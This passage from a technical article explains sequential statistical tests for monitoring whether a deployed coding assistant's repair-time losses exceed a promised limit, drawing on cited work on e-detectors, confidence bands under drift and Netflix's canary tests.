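| Turbine | 50 | 394 | 1,077 | 146 | 9% |

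Neither the product of bets nor the empirical-Bernstein test raised a false alarm in any of these settings. This version of the empirical-Bernstein test used adaptive weights and tested the same every-task hypothesis. The product was always the faster of the two. The plain average was faster still, but its delays are understated because a false alarm counts as a negative delay. It is also a weak baseline, since it makes no allowance for chance. The delays varied a great deal. On the satellite stream with a window of 50, the standard deviation of the product's delay was 284 steps, more than its mean.

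With a window of 50, the methods used only the most recent 50 observations, which shortened the product's delay on the turbine stream from 1,416 steps to 394. However, the proof of the false-alarm guarantee applies to the product over all tasks since monitoring began. If the window affects only the estimates of m and v, the proof still holds, because the bets still depend only on the past. If the window also removes old tasks from the product, the gambler's losses on those tasks are removed too, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. Timans and colleagues warn that a window makes false alarms more likely.

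In another test, averaging ten observations per step cut the product's delay on the outlier stream from 349 steps to 176, with a window of 50. But those 176 steps contain 1,760 observations, so larger batches help only an operator who already receives the data in batches.

### How long an average takes to move

Suppose the assistant has completed 10,000 tasks at an exceedance rate of 4%, and an update then raises the rate to 10%. After n more tasks, the running average is

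(400 + 0.1n)/(10,000 + n),

which reaches 5% at n = 2,000. At 50 tasks a day, this takes 40 working days. During that time customers experience about 200 exceedances, twice as many as a rate of 5% would produce, and the promise about the running average is still intact. If the update had come after 100,000 good tasks, it would take 20,000 further tasks.

A better test cannot remove this lag, because there is no violation to detect for the first 2,000 tasks. A valid test also needs a margin for chance. Even with the best constant bet for this history, chosen in hindsight, the alarm does not come until about 3,250 tasks after the update.

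The every-task promise fails on the first task after the update, but a betting test may be slow to react because the gambler must first win back the wealth she lost before it. With a constant bet of 1.05, the best one for a rate of 10%, her log wealth falls by an average of 0.024 per task while the rate is 4%. After 10,000 tasks her log wealth is down by 242, and she needs about 11,850 more tasks to recover and reach the threshold. The worst-case delay that Timans and colleagues derive also grows in proportion to the time of the change.

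Adaptive bets avoid most of these losses. If the gambler estimates the rate from the whole log, she bets almost nothing while the estimate is below 5%. But an average over the whole log rises slowly, so she doesn't start betting seriously until about 2,000 tasks after the update. If she applies the formula of Timans and colleagues to only the last 200 tasks, she makes small bets during the good period in response to chance runs of exceedances, and loses about 4.6 units of log wealth over 10,000 tasks. After the update she needs roughly 600 tasks. An operator can shorten this delay further by restarting the test from time to time, which requires a different kind of guarantee.

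### Why no band can always narrow

When the losses drift, the quantile of F̄_t moves, and the procedure might wrongly reject any of its positions. The operator therefore needs a band that covers F̄_t(x) at all values x and all times t together. A confidence sequence for a fixed quantile needs no band, because only one candidate value is the true one. Mineiro and Howard (2023) construct a band for the drifting case in *Time-Uniform Confidence Bands for the CDF under Nonstationarity*, but explain that no method can guarantee a band that narrows on every stream.

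The obstacle is that thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is defined by a game about a hidden threshold v. In each round, an adversary names a repair time x, a forecaster guesses whether x is at or below v, and the adversary declares the guess wrong. The adversary must keep all the answers so far consistent with at least one threshold. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds for which the adversary can do this, whatever the forecaster guesses.

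The adversary's best strategy is binary search. If v is a whole number of minutes from 0 to 1,023, there are 1,024 possible thresholds. In each round the adversary names a time that splits the remaining thresholds in half, so either answer leaves half of them, and the game lasts ten rounds. On a continuous scale the halving never has to stop, so the dimension is infinite. Hultberg and colleagues cite Rakhlin and colleagues (2015) and Alon and colleagues (2021) for the result that, under arbitrary dependence, the observed share of losses at or below x need not converge to F̄_t(x) uniformly over x.

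This can happen when losses follow a similar search. The first task takes 30 or 60 minutes, with equal probability. If it takes 30, the next one takes 40 or 50. If it takes 60, the next one takes 70 or 80. In general, the two possible values divide the current interval, initially 0 to 90 minutes, into thirds. The stream continues in the middle third after the lower value and in the top third after the higher value.

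After t tasks, all losses so far are below any value v inside the current gap, so the observed share below v is 100%. But in about half of the tasks, the loss was the lower of two equally likely values, and the higher one lies above v. Those tasks each had a 50% chance of a loss below v and the rest had a 100% chance, so the averaged probability F̄_t(v) is only about 75%.

More data cannot remove this difference. A second stream could contain exactly the same losses, each certain in advance, so that its averaged distribution equals the observed shares. A band that is valid for both streams must include both 100% and about 75% at v, however long the log is.

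The example works only because v depends on the log. At a limit fixed in advance, such as 30 minutes, the differences between outcomes and their probabilities average out under any dependence, and an interval for F̄_t(30) can always narrow. The impossibility therefore does not apply to the company's promise. Nor does it apply to a finite list of limits fixed in advance, if the operator divides α among them. If developers log repair times in multiples of five minutes up to 24 hours, a list of 288 limits covers every possible value. Dividing α equally among them increases log(1/α) by only log 288 ≈ 5.7.

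### A fixed grid of limits

Mineiro and Howard extend the list of limits to an infinite grid. They describe their bands as "always valid and sometimes trivial", meaning that the coverage guarantee always holds but the width may not shrink. In the basic version, the losses lie between 0 and 1, and level d of the grid (d = 1, 2, 3, ...) consists of the multiples of 1/2^d. Each point on level d has its own confidence sequence with an error probability of α/4^d. Since level d has about 2^d points, their error probabilities add up to α/2^d, and the total over all levels is α. The lower side of the band is allowed another α.

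The algorithm bounds F̄_t(x) from above using the nearest grid point at or above x on each level. An upper bound at that grid point also holds at x because F̄_t never decreases in x. The algorithm keeps the smallest of these bounds and stops at the first level where no loss lies between x and the grid point. A finer level would have the same count of losses and a smaller error level, so it could not improve the bound.

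Suppose the company again maps a repair time of L minutes to L/(L + 30). Thirty minutes maps to 0.5, which is on the first level, so its upper bound uses an error level of α/4. Twenty-five minutes maps to 0.4545, and the nearest grid point above it on the first four levels is also 0.5. The fifth level has a closer grid point at 0.469, or 26.5 minutes, but its error level is only α/1,024, which adds 6.9 to log(1/α).

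If nearly all repair times lie in a tiny part of the scale, only deep levels can separate them, and the band gets wider. Mineiro and Howard bound the width for averaged distributions with a density of at most 1/ξ on the unit interval. The bound grows with the square root of log(1/ξ), so a much more concentrated distribution makes the band only somewhat wider. In their simulations with independent data, the band took longer to reach a given width when the distribution was concentrated. For the most concentrated distributions, a simple time-uniform version of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band was narrower, but it is not valid under drift.

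They also simulated a drifting process in which the more often values had fallen on one side of one half, the more likely later values were to fall on that side. The values drifted towards 0 in one run and towards 1 in another, and the band covered the averaged distribution in both.

### Gaps that split where the losses fall

Hultberg and colleagues replace the fixed grid with one built from the losses as they arrive. At any time, the earlier losses divide the scale into gaps, and a new loss that falls strictly inside a gap splits it in two. For a value x, let N be the number of times a new loss has split the gap containing x. Of these losses, A were at or below x and B were above it, so N = A + B.

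Suppose the first four tasks take 20, 45, 10 and 35 minutes, and x is 30. The first loss splits the whole scale at 20, and the second splits the gap above 20 at 45. The third falls outside the gap from 20 to 45, so it doesn't count. The fourth splits that gap at 35. This gives N = 3, A = 1 and B = 2. N is also the number of comparisons needed to locate x in a binary search tree built by inserting the losses in order of arrival.

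For a fixed λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − α,

F̂_t(x) − A/t − ρ ≤ F̄_t(x) ≤ F̂_t(x) + B/t + ρ

at all times t and all values x, where F̂_t(x) is the observed share of losses at or below x and

ρ = λ/8 + (N·log 2 + log(2/α))/(λt).

Apart from the term N·log 2, ρ is the margin of the straight-line boundary for a single quantile. The extra term comes from dividing wealth among the gaps. Each gap has an account, and when a loss splits a gap, each of the two new gaps gets half of its wealth. Hultberg and colleagues prove that the total over all accounts is a wealth process, so Ville's inequality bounds all of them at once. The account for x has been halved N times, and each halving contributes log 2 to the extra term. The term A/t arises because the lower bound leaves out the A losses at or below x that split its gap, and B/t arises because the upper bound leaves out the B losses above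 x that split its gap.

Since a fixed λ would again stop the band from narrowing, they run the bound for λ = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, divide α among these versions, and use the best one at each point. The width at x is then of order

√((N + log log t + log(1/α))/t).

For independent losses from one continuous distribution, the largest N over all x grows like 4.3·log t, and the band narrows at the rate √(log t/t). It is an open question whether a band that must also be valid under arbitrary dependence could attain the faster iterated-logarithm rate on these losses.

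With such losses, the gap around the true 95th percentile has split about 16 or 17 times after 10,000 tasks, and the margins there are about 3.1 percentage points at α = 0.05. Hultberg and colleagues also have a sharper version that, like the sharper straight-line boundary, replaces Hoeffding's term with the exact expected value for a coin flip. It remains valid for an average of changing probabilities, by the same kind of averaging argument used for the constant bet. Its margins are about 1.5 points below and 1.3 above. The double-stitched band of Howard and Ramdas had an upper margin of 1.7 points at this sample size, even though it assumes a single distribution. A band that is valid under drift therefore need not be wider at practical sample sizes.

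The gaps depend only on the order of the losses, so any increasing transformation of the scale leaves the band unchanged. Mineiro and Howard had speculated that such a band might exist. Hultberg and colleagues compared their band with the fixed-grid band on 10,000 independent losses, which they transformed to be more or less concentrated. Their band stayed the same at every quantile level, while the fixed-grid band got wider as the losses became more concentrated. They also ran both methods on Mineiro and Howard's self-reinforcing process, with 1,000 observations in each of two runs. Most settings had only one run, so the experiments provide little evidence about typical widths. Both constructions also extend to importance-weighted data.

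In these experiments, Hultberg and colleagues further tightened their own band without increasing the error probability. They used the fact that the averaged distribution changes slowly, since one more task moves F̄_t(x) by at most 1/t. A lower bound of 0.94 after 9,999 tasks therefore guarantees at least 0.9399 after 10,000, even if a new split has just widened the band. They did not apply this to the fixed grid because it hardly benefits.

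The order of arrival can also make their band useless. In the stream that follows a binary search, every loss splits the gap containing v, so N = t and the band at v runs from 0 to 1. A steady upward trend can have the same effect. If repair times started at ten minutes and rose by one second per task, each of the first 1,200 losses would split the gap containing 30 minutes, and the band would give no information there. Ordinary variation between tasks makes new maxima much rarer, and rounding also limits N, which cannot exceed the number of distinct values in the log. The fixed grid and a constant bet against the 30-minute limit don't depend on the order of the losses. In this example, the bet would count 1,200 tasks within the limit.

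## Raising an alarm when the tail gets worse

So far the company has compared repair times with a limit of 30 minutes. If it has no agreed limit, or wants to know whether the assistant has become worse than it was in testing, it needs a baseline sample, which is a set of labelled losses from before deployment. The baseline also has sampling error, so the company has to allow for error in both sets of data.

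### Comparing deployment with a baseline

Podkopaev and Ramdas do this for the mean loss. Their hypothesis is that the mean in deployment is at most the baseline mean plus a tolerance ε, the increase that the operator is willing to ignore. The test has three steps:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound U on the baseline mean, with error level α_S. One ordinary bound is enough, because the baseline sample doesn't grow.
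2. After each deployment loss, compute a lower bound B_t on the deployment mean from a confidence sequence with error level α_T.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as B_t > U + ε.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α_S + α_T. If the hypothesis is true and both bounds are correct, then B_t is at most the deployment mean, which is at most the baseline mean plus ε, which is at most U + ε. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail. Podkopaev and Ramdas usually give each bound half the error level. The same argument works for a relative tolerance, with an alarm at B_t > (1 + ε)U.

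The main simulation used 1,000 baseline cases and a tolerance of five percentage points on a classifier's error rate. The upper bound on the baseline error rate was about 2.5 points above the observed rate, so an alarm required the lower bound on the deployment error rate to be about 7.5 points above the observed baseline rate. The simulation drew up to 2,000 deployment cases from each of 20 mixtures of the two classes, and repeated this 250 times. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses detected harmful mixtures more often than Hoeffding's bound did, and the betting bound detected them most often.

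In their experiment with corrupted digits, they ran the test 50 times per corruption, with a tolerance of ten points. Only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest of these corruptions to a human eye. Another experiment used small colour photographs and a predictor that gave a set of possible labels, tuned to miss the true one at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of five points, only the densest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

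Podkopaev and Ramdas compared this approach with conformal test martingales, which bet against the hypothesis that the order of the data doesn't matter. These tests often missed a harmful change that had happened before monitoring began, because the deployment data then showed no further change. They also responded similarly to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift, because without a baseline they can detect that the data have changed but not whether the loss has risen by more than an acceptable amount.

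### A baseline for the 95th percentile

For a quantile, the upper bound on the baseline is an order statistic. With 1,000 baseline losses, p = 0.95 and α_S = 0.025, it is the 964th smallest loss. This bound is too low only if at least 964 losses fall below the true 95th percentile, leaving at most 36 at or above that percentile. The number at or above it averages at least 50, and the probability of 36 or fewer is at most about 2.1%. With the 963rd smallest loss, the corresponding probability would be 3.1%, which exceeds α_S. An upper bound at this error level requires at least 72 baseline losses.

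Once the company has the baseline, U is known, so the company can set the limit q0 to U plus the tolerance and let a gambler bet on exceedances of q0, as in the test of the 30-minute promise. With α_T = 0.025, her wealth must reach 40 to raise an alarm, instead of 20. At a true exceedance rate of 10%, the best bet then takes about 180 tasks to raise the alarm, instead of 145. The company can also use a confidence sequence for the deployment percentile and raise the alarm when its lower end exceeds q0.

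The baseline losses must come from a single distribution, but the deployment losses may drift and depend on one another. The hypothesis is then that each task's loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the baseline percentile plus the tolerance, whatever came before it. If U is at least the baseline percentile, the loss is no more likely to exceed U plus the tolerance, so the gambler's game is still unfavourable to her.

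The bound on the baseline, U, makes the test less sensitive, even with no tolerance. With 1,000 baseline losses, U is the 964th, and a new loss from the baseline distribution exceeds it only 3.7% of the time on average. The gambler can expect to make money only if that rate rises above 5%. If repair times are exponential with a mean of nine minutes, the true 95th percentile is 27.0 minutes, but U averages about 29.8. With 10,000 baseline losses, U would be the 9,543rd and average about 27.8. A larger baseline therefore helps the test detect small deteriorations, which no amount of deployment data can reveal if the deployment percentile stays below U.

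Splitting the error level unequally has a much smaller effect. With 0.01 for the baseline and 0.04 for deployment, U moves from the 964th to the 966th loss, and the wait at a 10% exceedance rate falls by about 23 tasks.

### Tolerance in minutes or in exceedances

The company can set its tolerance in minutes, for example by ignoring an increase of up to five minutes in the 95th percentile. It can also allow more tasks to exceed the baseline percentile, for example 7% instead of 5%. The gambler then bets on whether each task exceeds U itself, with a permitted rate of 7%.

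The two tolerances can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose 96 tasks in 100 need five minutes and four need 45. If the share of long tasks rises to 6%, the 95th percentile jumps from five minutes to 45. That change is far outside a tolerance of five minutes but within a tolerance of two percentage points. Suppose instead that repair times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of two. If every task takes two minutes longer, the 95th percentile rises by only two minutes, but 26% of tasks exceed its old value.

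A tolerance in minutes suits a company whose customers wouldn't notice a few extra minutes, while a tolerance in exceedances suits one staffed to handle a certain number of difficult tasks. The exceedance tolerance also works for losses that are ranked grades, where adding five to a grade would mean nothing. But it slows detection: at a true rate of 10%, the gambler needs about 600 tasks if the permitted rate is 7%, compared with 180 if it is 5%.

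If the company already has a limit of 30 minutes, it can directly compare the rates at which tasks exceed that limit before and after release. Scoring each task 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise gives a loss to which the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas applies without change. If 40 of 1,000 baseline tasks exceed the limit, the upper bound on the baseline rate is about 5.4%. A tolerance of two percentage points would raise the permitted rate to 7.4%.

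### Change after a long good period

These tests are slow to raise an alarm when the assistant works well for months and then gets worse. In the earlier example, a gambler with a constant bet of 1.05 needed about 11,850 bad tasks to raise an alarm after 10,000 good ones. She needed nearly all of those bad tasks just to win back her losses.

A new gambler who started on the first bad task would have none of these losses. Nobody knows which task that will be, so Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, start a new gambler at every task and add up their money. Let E_t be the factor by which the bet on task t multiplies wealth. If all the gamblers make the same bet, their total is

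R_t = (R_{t−1} + 1)·E_t, with R_0 = 0.

The 1 is the dollar that the new gambler brings. The operator raises an alarm when R_t reaches a threshold A. The operator has to store only the gamblers' total wealth, even when thousands are playing.

With a threshold of A, the average run length, the expected number of tasks before a false alarm, is at least A. To prove it, suppose the exceedance rate never goes above 5%. Given the past, E_t then has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected value of R_t is at most R_{t−1} + 1. On average, the total grows by no more than the one dollar that each new gambler brings. This is still true if play stops at the alarm or after m tasks, whichever comes first. If τ is the time of the alarm, then

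A·P(τ ≤ m) ≤ E[R_min(τ,m)] ≤ E[min(τ, m)] ≤ E[τ].

The first inequality holds because the total is never negative and is at least A if the alarm has gone off. If E[τ] is infinite, there is nothing to prove. If it is finite, the alarm is certain to go off, so P(τ ≤ m) approaches 1 as m grows, and E[τ] must be at least A.

The proof allows the losses to drift and to depend on one another, as long as no task has an exceedance rate above 5%. Shin and colleagues call a nonnegative process an e-detector if its expected value at every stopping time is at most the expected stopping time. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. So if the company doesn't know how bad a deterioration will be, it can run the recursion with a few different bets and compare the average of the totals with A.

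#### How long detection takes

For A = 10,000, the gambler who starts with the first bad task needs a log wealth of 9.2. At a growth rate of 0.0207 per task, this takes about 450 tasks, however long the good period was. The wait is proportional to the logarithm of A, so it would be about 330 tasks for A = 1,000 and 560 for A = 100,000.

These estimates are cautious because they leave out the other gamblers, whose money the operator also adds to the total. During a good period at a 4% exceedance rate, R_t averages about 94, and gamblers who join soon after the change also make money. A rough calculation that includes all the gamblers gives an average detection delay of 200 to 250 tasks for A = 10,000.

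Shin and colleagues also describe a version that follows only the richest gambler,

M_t = max(M_{t−1}, 1)·E_t, with M_0 = 0.

This is a form of CUSUM, a classical method for detecting changes. Since M_t is never larger than R_t, the same threshold A is valid, but M_t never reaches it sooner. Using M_t can make the average run length higher than necessary, which is of little use if detection is slower. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum R_t when A is the only threshold the operator can justify.

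With bets that adapt to the data, however, the sum R_t can trigger an alarm even when no gambler has won anything. Suppose the gamblers bet nothing while the estimated exceedance rate is below 5%. Each E_t is then 1, so R_t grows by one dollar per task and the alarm goes off at task 10,000 even though the assistant has worked well throughout. The average run length is still at least A, as guaranteed. The richest gambler's wealth, M_t, would stay at 1 and trigger no alarm. An operator who uses the sum should therefore keep some money at stake even when the estimated rate is below 5%, for example with constant bets.

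Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method by looking for an improvement in a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, using the points difference in each game. They assumed only that a difference never exceeds 80 points, and bet against the hypothesis that the team was losing by at least one point on average. With a threshold of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team in 2014. This is a single series with a change that is easy to see in hindsight, so it illustrates the method but does not measure its typical delay.

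### Which false-alarm guarantee to choose

The e-detector with A = 10,000 has a weaker guarantee than the single gambler, which has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An operator who runs the e-detector long enough should expect false alarms, though at 50 tasks a day they come at most once in 200 working days on average. The proof also shows that the probability of a false alarm in the first m tasks is at most m/A, which is 10% for a month of 1,000 tasks.

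Many gamblers can together meet the stricter guarantee if their starting money totals at most one dollar. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, suggest giving the gambler who starts at task s an amount proportional to 1/(s·log²(es)), where e is the base of the natural logarithm. If the alarm is raised when the gamblers' combined money reaches 1/α, the probability of a false alarm over the whole deployment is at most α, by Ville's inequality. But later gamblers start with less money, so they take longer to reach the threshold.

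The table shows roughly how many tasks are needed to raise an alarm after the exceedance rate rises from 4% to 10%, with a bet of 1.05. For the two methods with many gamblers, it counts only the money of the gambler who starts with the first bad task.

| Good tasks before the change | One gambler, α = 0.05 | Shrinking starting money, α = 0.05 | One dollar each, A = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 170 | 450 |
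| 10,000 | 11,850 | 840 | 450 |
| 100,000 | 117,000 | 970 | 450 |

With shrinking starting money, the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time before the change. Saha and Ramdas prove that this growth is largely unavoidable for any detector that has a fixed lifetime false-alarm probability and works equally well for changes at any time up to a distant horizon.

For an assistant that runs indefinitely, a guaranteed average run length is usually the better choice. After a false alarm, the operator investigates, resets R_t to zero and resumes monitoring. The average time to the next false alarm is again at least A, and real deteriorations don't become harder to detect as the deployment ages. A fixed lifetime probability of false alarm suits a trial with an end date, or an alarm with irreversible consequences, such as terminating a contract.

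If the limit comes from a baseline, the two guarantees have to be stated separately. With α_S = 0.025, there is up to a 2.5% chance that U is too low, and false alarms may then be much more frequent than A implies. So, with probability at least 97.5% over the baseline sample, the average run length is at least A.

### When the normal level is unknown

An operator without a limit or a baseline can still look for a change within the deployment. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, begin with a single confidence sequence and raise an alarm when two of its intervals do not overlap. If nothing changes, the coverage guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α. But each new interval is computed from all the data so far, so the intervals move more slowly after a long good period. The detection delay grows roughly as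 the square root of the length of that period.

Their main method adds a backward confidence sequence, which starts from the latest observation and works back in time. Its first intervals use only recent data, so a long good period beforehand does not prevent it from detecting a change. After every observation, the operator computes a new backward sequence and raises an alarm if it is inconsistent with the forward one. For the company, an alarm would mean that the 95th percentile is demonstrably higher over some recent stretch than it was early in the deployment.

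If there is no change, the forward sequence and each of the first n backward sequences each have a probability of at most α of ever failing. The probability of a false alarm within n tasks is therefore at most (n + 1)α. Summing the probabilities that no alarm has occurred by each task gives an average run length of roughly 1/(2α), and the theorem guarantees at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. An average of 10,000 tasks before a false alarm requires an α of about 0.00005.

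Let u be the number of observations after the change needed for the combined widths of the two sequences to fall below the size of the change. If the forward sequence has been correct up to the change, the expected delay before the alarm is at most 3u/(1 − α). This bound doesn't grow with the length of the good period. In one simulated run, the mean of normally distributed data rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the alarm came 464 observations later.

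The method works with any confidence sequence. Shekhar and Ramdas apply it to whole distributions, using the constant-width band of Howard and Ramdas, and to harmful increases in a model's mean loss. The company would use a sequence for the 95th percentile alone. In another paper, *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) start a new forward confidence sequence at every observation and raise an alarm when the intervals of all the active sequences have no value in common. This improves the guaranteed average run length to 1/α.

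#### Ruling out every constant rate

Saha and Ramdas instead adapt the e-detector. For exceedances of a fixed limit, the unknown is the exceedance rate. For each possible rate r, a new gambler starts at every task and bets that the rate is not r. The operator totals the gamblers' money separately for each r and raises an alarm when even the smallest total reaches A. An alarm means that no constant exceedance rate plausibly explains the whole log.

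If the rate has never changed, one of these totals belongs to the true rate, and that total is an ordinary e-detector. The smallest total is never larger than that one, so the average run length is again at least A. "Non-partitioned" here means that nobody has to specify in advance which rates are normal and which are bad. The method also detects improvements.

For a late change, the delay is approximately log A divided by the distance between the new distribution and the old one. If the rate rises from 4% to 10%, this distance is kl(0.10, 0.04) = 0.0335, and the delay is about 275 tasks for A = 10,000. The test against a 5% limit takes longer, roughly 450 tasks, because it doesn't use the good period to estimate the normal rate of 4%, as the detector does.

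The approximation can greatly underestimate the delay. In a simulation with outcomes of 0 or 1, Saha and Ramdas raised the mean from 0.3 to 0.5 and used a threshold of 100,000. The approximation predicted a delay of 132 observations, but a conservative version of the detector had a median delay of 314. Most of the difference came from the limited amount of data before the change.

They also compared their detector with repeated confidence sequences on normal data, with a change after 500 observations, a threshold of 1,000 and 4,000 repetitions. When the mean shifted by one standard deviation, the average delay was 17.3 observations for their detector and 28.5 for repeated confidence sequences. The advantage was much smaller for a shift of two standard deviations, with average delays of 5.2 and 6.3. The exact detector has to track every earlier starting point, so its computation per task grows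 with the age of the deployment.

If the exceedance rate before a change is unknown, no method can reliably detect a change that comes too early. Suppose the rate is 4% for the first 20 tasks and 10% from then on. A stream with a constant rate of 10% would look almost the same. Saha and Ramdas prove a bound that limits the chance of ever detecting this change to 40% when the lifetime false-alarm probability is 5%. The problem disappears if the exceedance rate has a fixed limit of 5%, because a constant rate of 10% also violates that limit.

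### When the model changes

Evidence about an old version of a model may not apply to the new one, so a company that wants to know whether the current version meets the promised limit has to start a new test with each release. To keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm on any version at 5%, it must divide that 5% among the versions.

If a developer plans twelve releases, it can give each one a false-alarm probability of 0.05/12, which raises the rough wait at a 10% exceedance rate from 145 tasks to 265. If the number of releases is unknown, version j can have a share of 6α/(π²j²), since these shares add up to α. The wait would then be about 170 tasks for the first version and about 390 for the tenth.

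The company can avoid this division by letting one gambler keep her money from version to version. Her wealth tests the hypothesis that no version has ever broken the limit, so she can use the full 5%. But her alarm doesn't show which version broke the limit, and it comes later if earlier versions stayed within the limit for a long time.

With an e-detector, new releases don't require any division. The operator resets R_t to zero at each release and keeps the threshold A. Resetting can only lower R_t, so the proof still applies and the average run length is at least A across all versions together. However, each reset discards evidence. If each version handles only 200 tasks, a doubling of the exceedance rate may never produce an alarm, although a detector without resets would have found it. It is therefore better to let R_t continue through small, frequent updates and reset it only when a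 release changes the assistant substantially.

If the company compares every release with the original assistant, it uses the same U each time, so all false alarms caused by a failure of U come from a single error. The company therefore needs to divide only the versions' 2.5% among the releases, not the baseline's 2.5%. If it instead compares each release with its predecessor, it must also divide the baseline's 2.5% among the new values of U. This choice also permits a gradual decline, since ten releases in a row could each add four minutes to the 95th percentile without exceeding a five-minute tolerance.

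An assurance doesn't carry over to a new model either. If the company wants a 95% probability that all the assurances it ever gives are correct, it must divide the error level among them in the same way.

### Play delay at Netflix

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes canary tests at Netflix, in which a random group of users receives a new version of an application and a control group keeps the old one. Netflix had used tests designed for a single look at the data, but developers ran them repeatedly to catch problems early. The company so built sequential tests into its delivery process to alert developers to defective releases.

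Netflix measures play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of a title. Its engineers regard very long delays as a severe defect even if they are rare, and a new version can make them more common without changing the mean. Lindon and colleagues therefore test whether the new version is at least as good as the old one at every quantile. If it is, its expected loss is no higher under any loss function that never decreases with delay, so developers don't have to agree on how much worse a ten-second delay is than a five-second one.

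The test puts the constant-width band of Howard and Ramdas around each group's distribution, each at half the error level. It rejects the new version as soon as the bands show that its delay is higher at some quantile. The control group replaces the baseline sample. Because the two groups run at the same time, a busy evening or a slow network affects both. With a baseline from last month, such a slowdown would look like a fault of the new version.

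In one release, the test detected longer play delays after about 65 seconds at an error level of 1%. With 99% confidence, the median delay had risen by 11 to 255 milliseconds and the 75th percentile by 51 to 635 milliseconds. In another release, a bug stopped playback on several types of device. Failed attempts have no play delay, so the test compared the times between successful starts, and it detected the problem in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. Both examples are selected successes, and the paper gives no count of missed defects or false alarms in operation.

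Developers also need a canary test to end when nothing is wrong. Lindon and colleagues let them choose a tolerance for the largest difference between the two distributions, measured as a difference in probability. The test accepts the new version once the bands rule out a harmful difference larger than the tolerance. Since the bands keep narrowing, developers can calculate the maximum number of observations in advance.

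Netflix can use a constant-width band because its data arrive quickly. To detect a rise in the exceedance rate from 5% to 10% at an error level of 1%, the bands would need roughly 14,500 observations in each group. At 50 tasks a day, the company with the coding assistant would need more than a year to collect that many in one group. It would do better to compare only the 95th percentile or the exceedance rate at one limit.

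## Losses that are seen late, rarely or only through a proxy

Netflix knows the play delay as soon as a title starts. The company with the coding assistant has to wait to learn its losses, because a developer may not open the code until next week, and a bug may take a month to surface. Checking outputs by hand would be faster, but the company can't afford to do it for every task. Lenders and doctors have the same problem when their models predict future outcomes. An operator in this position can wait for the losses, review a sample of outputs, or monitor a proxy that is available immediately.

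### Late losses

The simplest approach is to settle the gambler's bets in the order losses reach the log. This is valid if a task's delay is independent of its loss, because the next loss to arrive is then as likely as any other to be an exceedance.

But delay and loss are often related. Suppose 4% of tasks are exceedances, so the assistant is within its limit, and the company handles 50 tasks a day. Developers complain about exceedances on the same day but log the other tasks ten working days later. So the log at first contains only exceedances, two a day. A gambler with a constant bet of 1.05 doubles her money on each one and raises a false alarm on the third day.

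In the opposite case, developers log clean tasks on the same day and exceedances ten days later. If 10% of tasks are exceedances, the log gains 45 clean tasks a day and no exceedances for the first ten days. The gambler who stakes half her money on clean tasks needs 116 of them before the company can give an assurance, so the company gives a false one on the third day.

With a steady volume of tasks, the log has the right mix after ten days. But if the volume doubles every ten days, the early complaints come from twice as many tasks as the late reports. Then 7.7% of newly logged losses would be exceedances while the growth lasted, although the true rate is 4%.

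#### Counting the missing reports

The company can avoid this bias by keeping the tasks in order of delivery and making a cautious assumption about each missing loss. For an alarm, it counts every unreported task as clean. If the bet is constant, the gambler's wealth over the first s tasks is then at most what it would be with all reports in. Ville's inequality limits the chance that this full-information wealth reaches 20 at any s, so the company may recalculate whenever a report arrives, try every cutoff s, and raise the alarm if the wealth at any of them reaches 20. For an assurance, it counts every unreported task as an exceedance. Both guarantees hold however delay and loss are related.

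If exceedances are reported immediately, the alarm comes as early as it would with complete data. If every report takes ten working days, the alarm comes that much later. At a true exceedance rate of 10%, the gambler needs about 145 tasks, or three days, but the company will have delivered about 645 tasks when the delayed alarm comes. Better bets can shorten the three days but not the reporting delay.

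Tasks that nobody ever reports permanently weaken the monitoring. If 2% of tasks go unreported and all of those are exceedances, the gambler sees a rate of 8% instead of 10%, and her wait grows from 145 tasks to about 370. For an assistant with a true rate of 1% whose missing tasks are all clean, the assurance takes about 610 tasks instead of 120. If more than 5% of tasks are never reported, the company can't expect to give the assurance at all.

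Monitoring exceedances instead of repair times shortens some delays. Once a developer has spent 31 minutes on a task, the task counts as an exceedance, even if the repair goes on for another week.

### Reviewing a sample

The company can also pay an engineer to repair some of the outputs straight away. Suppose it reviews task t with probability π_t, which it chooses before anyone knows the loss. Let A_t be 1 if the review takes place and 0 otherwise, and let

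Z_t = A_t·1{L_t > q0}/π_t.

If the task's exceedance rate is r_t, then Z_t equals 1/π_t with probability π_t·r_t and zero otherwise. Its expected value is therefore r_t, so it is an unbiased estimate of the unknown exceedance. The probability π_t may depend on anything known about the task and its output, but the random draw must not depend on the loss.

The gambler can bet on Z_t as she did on exceedances, multiplying her wealth by 1 + λ(Z_t − 0.05). λ can still range from 0 to 20 because Z_t is never negative, and the false-alarm guarantee is unchanged.

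Small review probabilities increase the variance of Z_t. At an exceedance rate of 10%, the variance is 0.09 if the company reviews every task, 0.99 if it reviews one in ten, and 9.99 if it reviews one in a hundred. The table shows roughly how long an alarm takes at that exceedance rate with the best constant bet.

| Share of tasks reviewed | Value of Z_t for an exceedance found | Tasks until alarm | Reviews until alarm |
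|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 145 | 145 |
| 50% | 2 | 300 | 150 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,540 | 154 |
| 1% | 100 | 15,500 | 155 |

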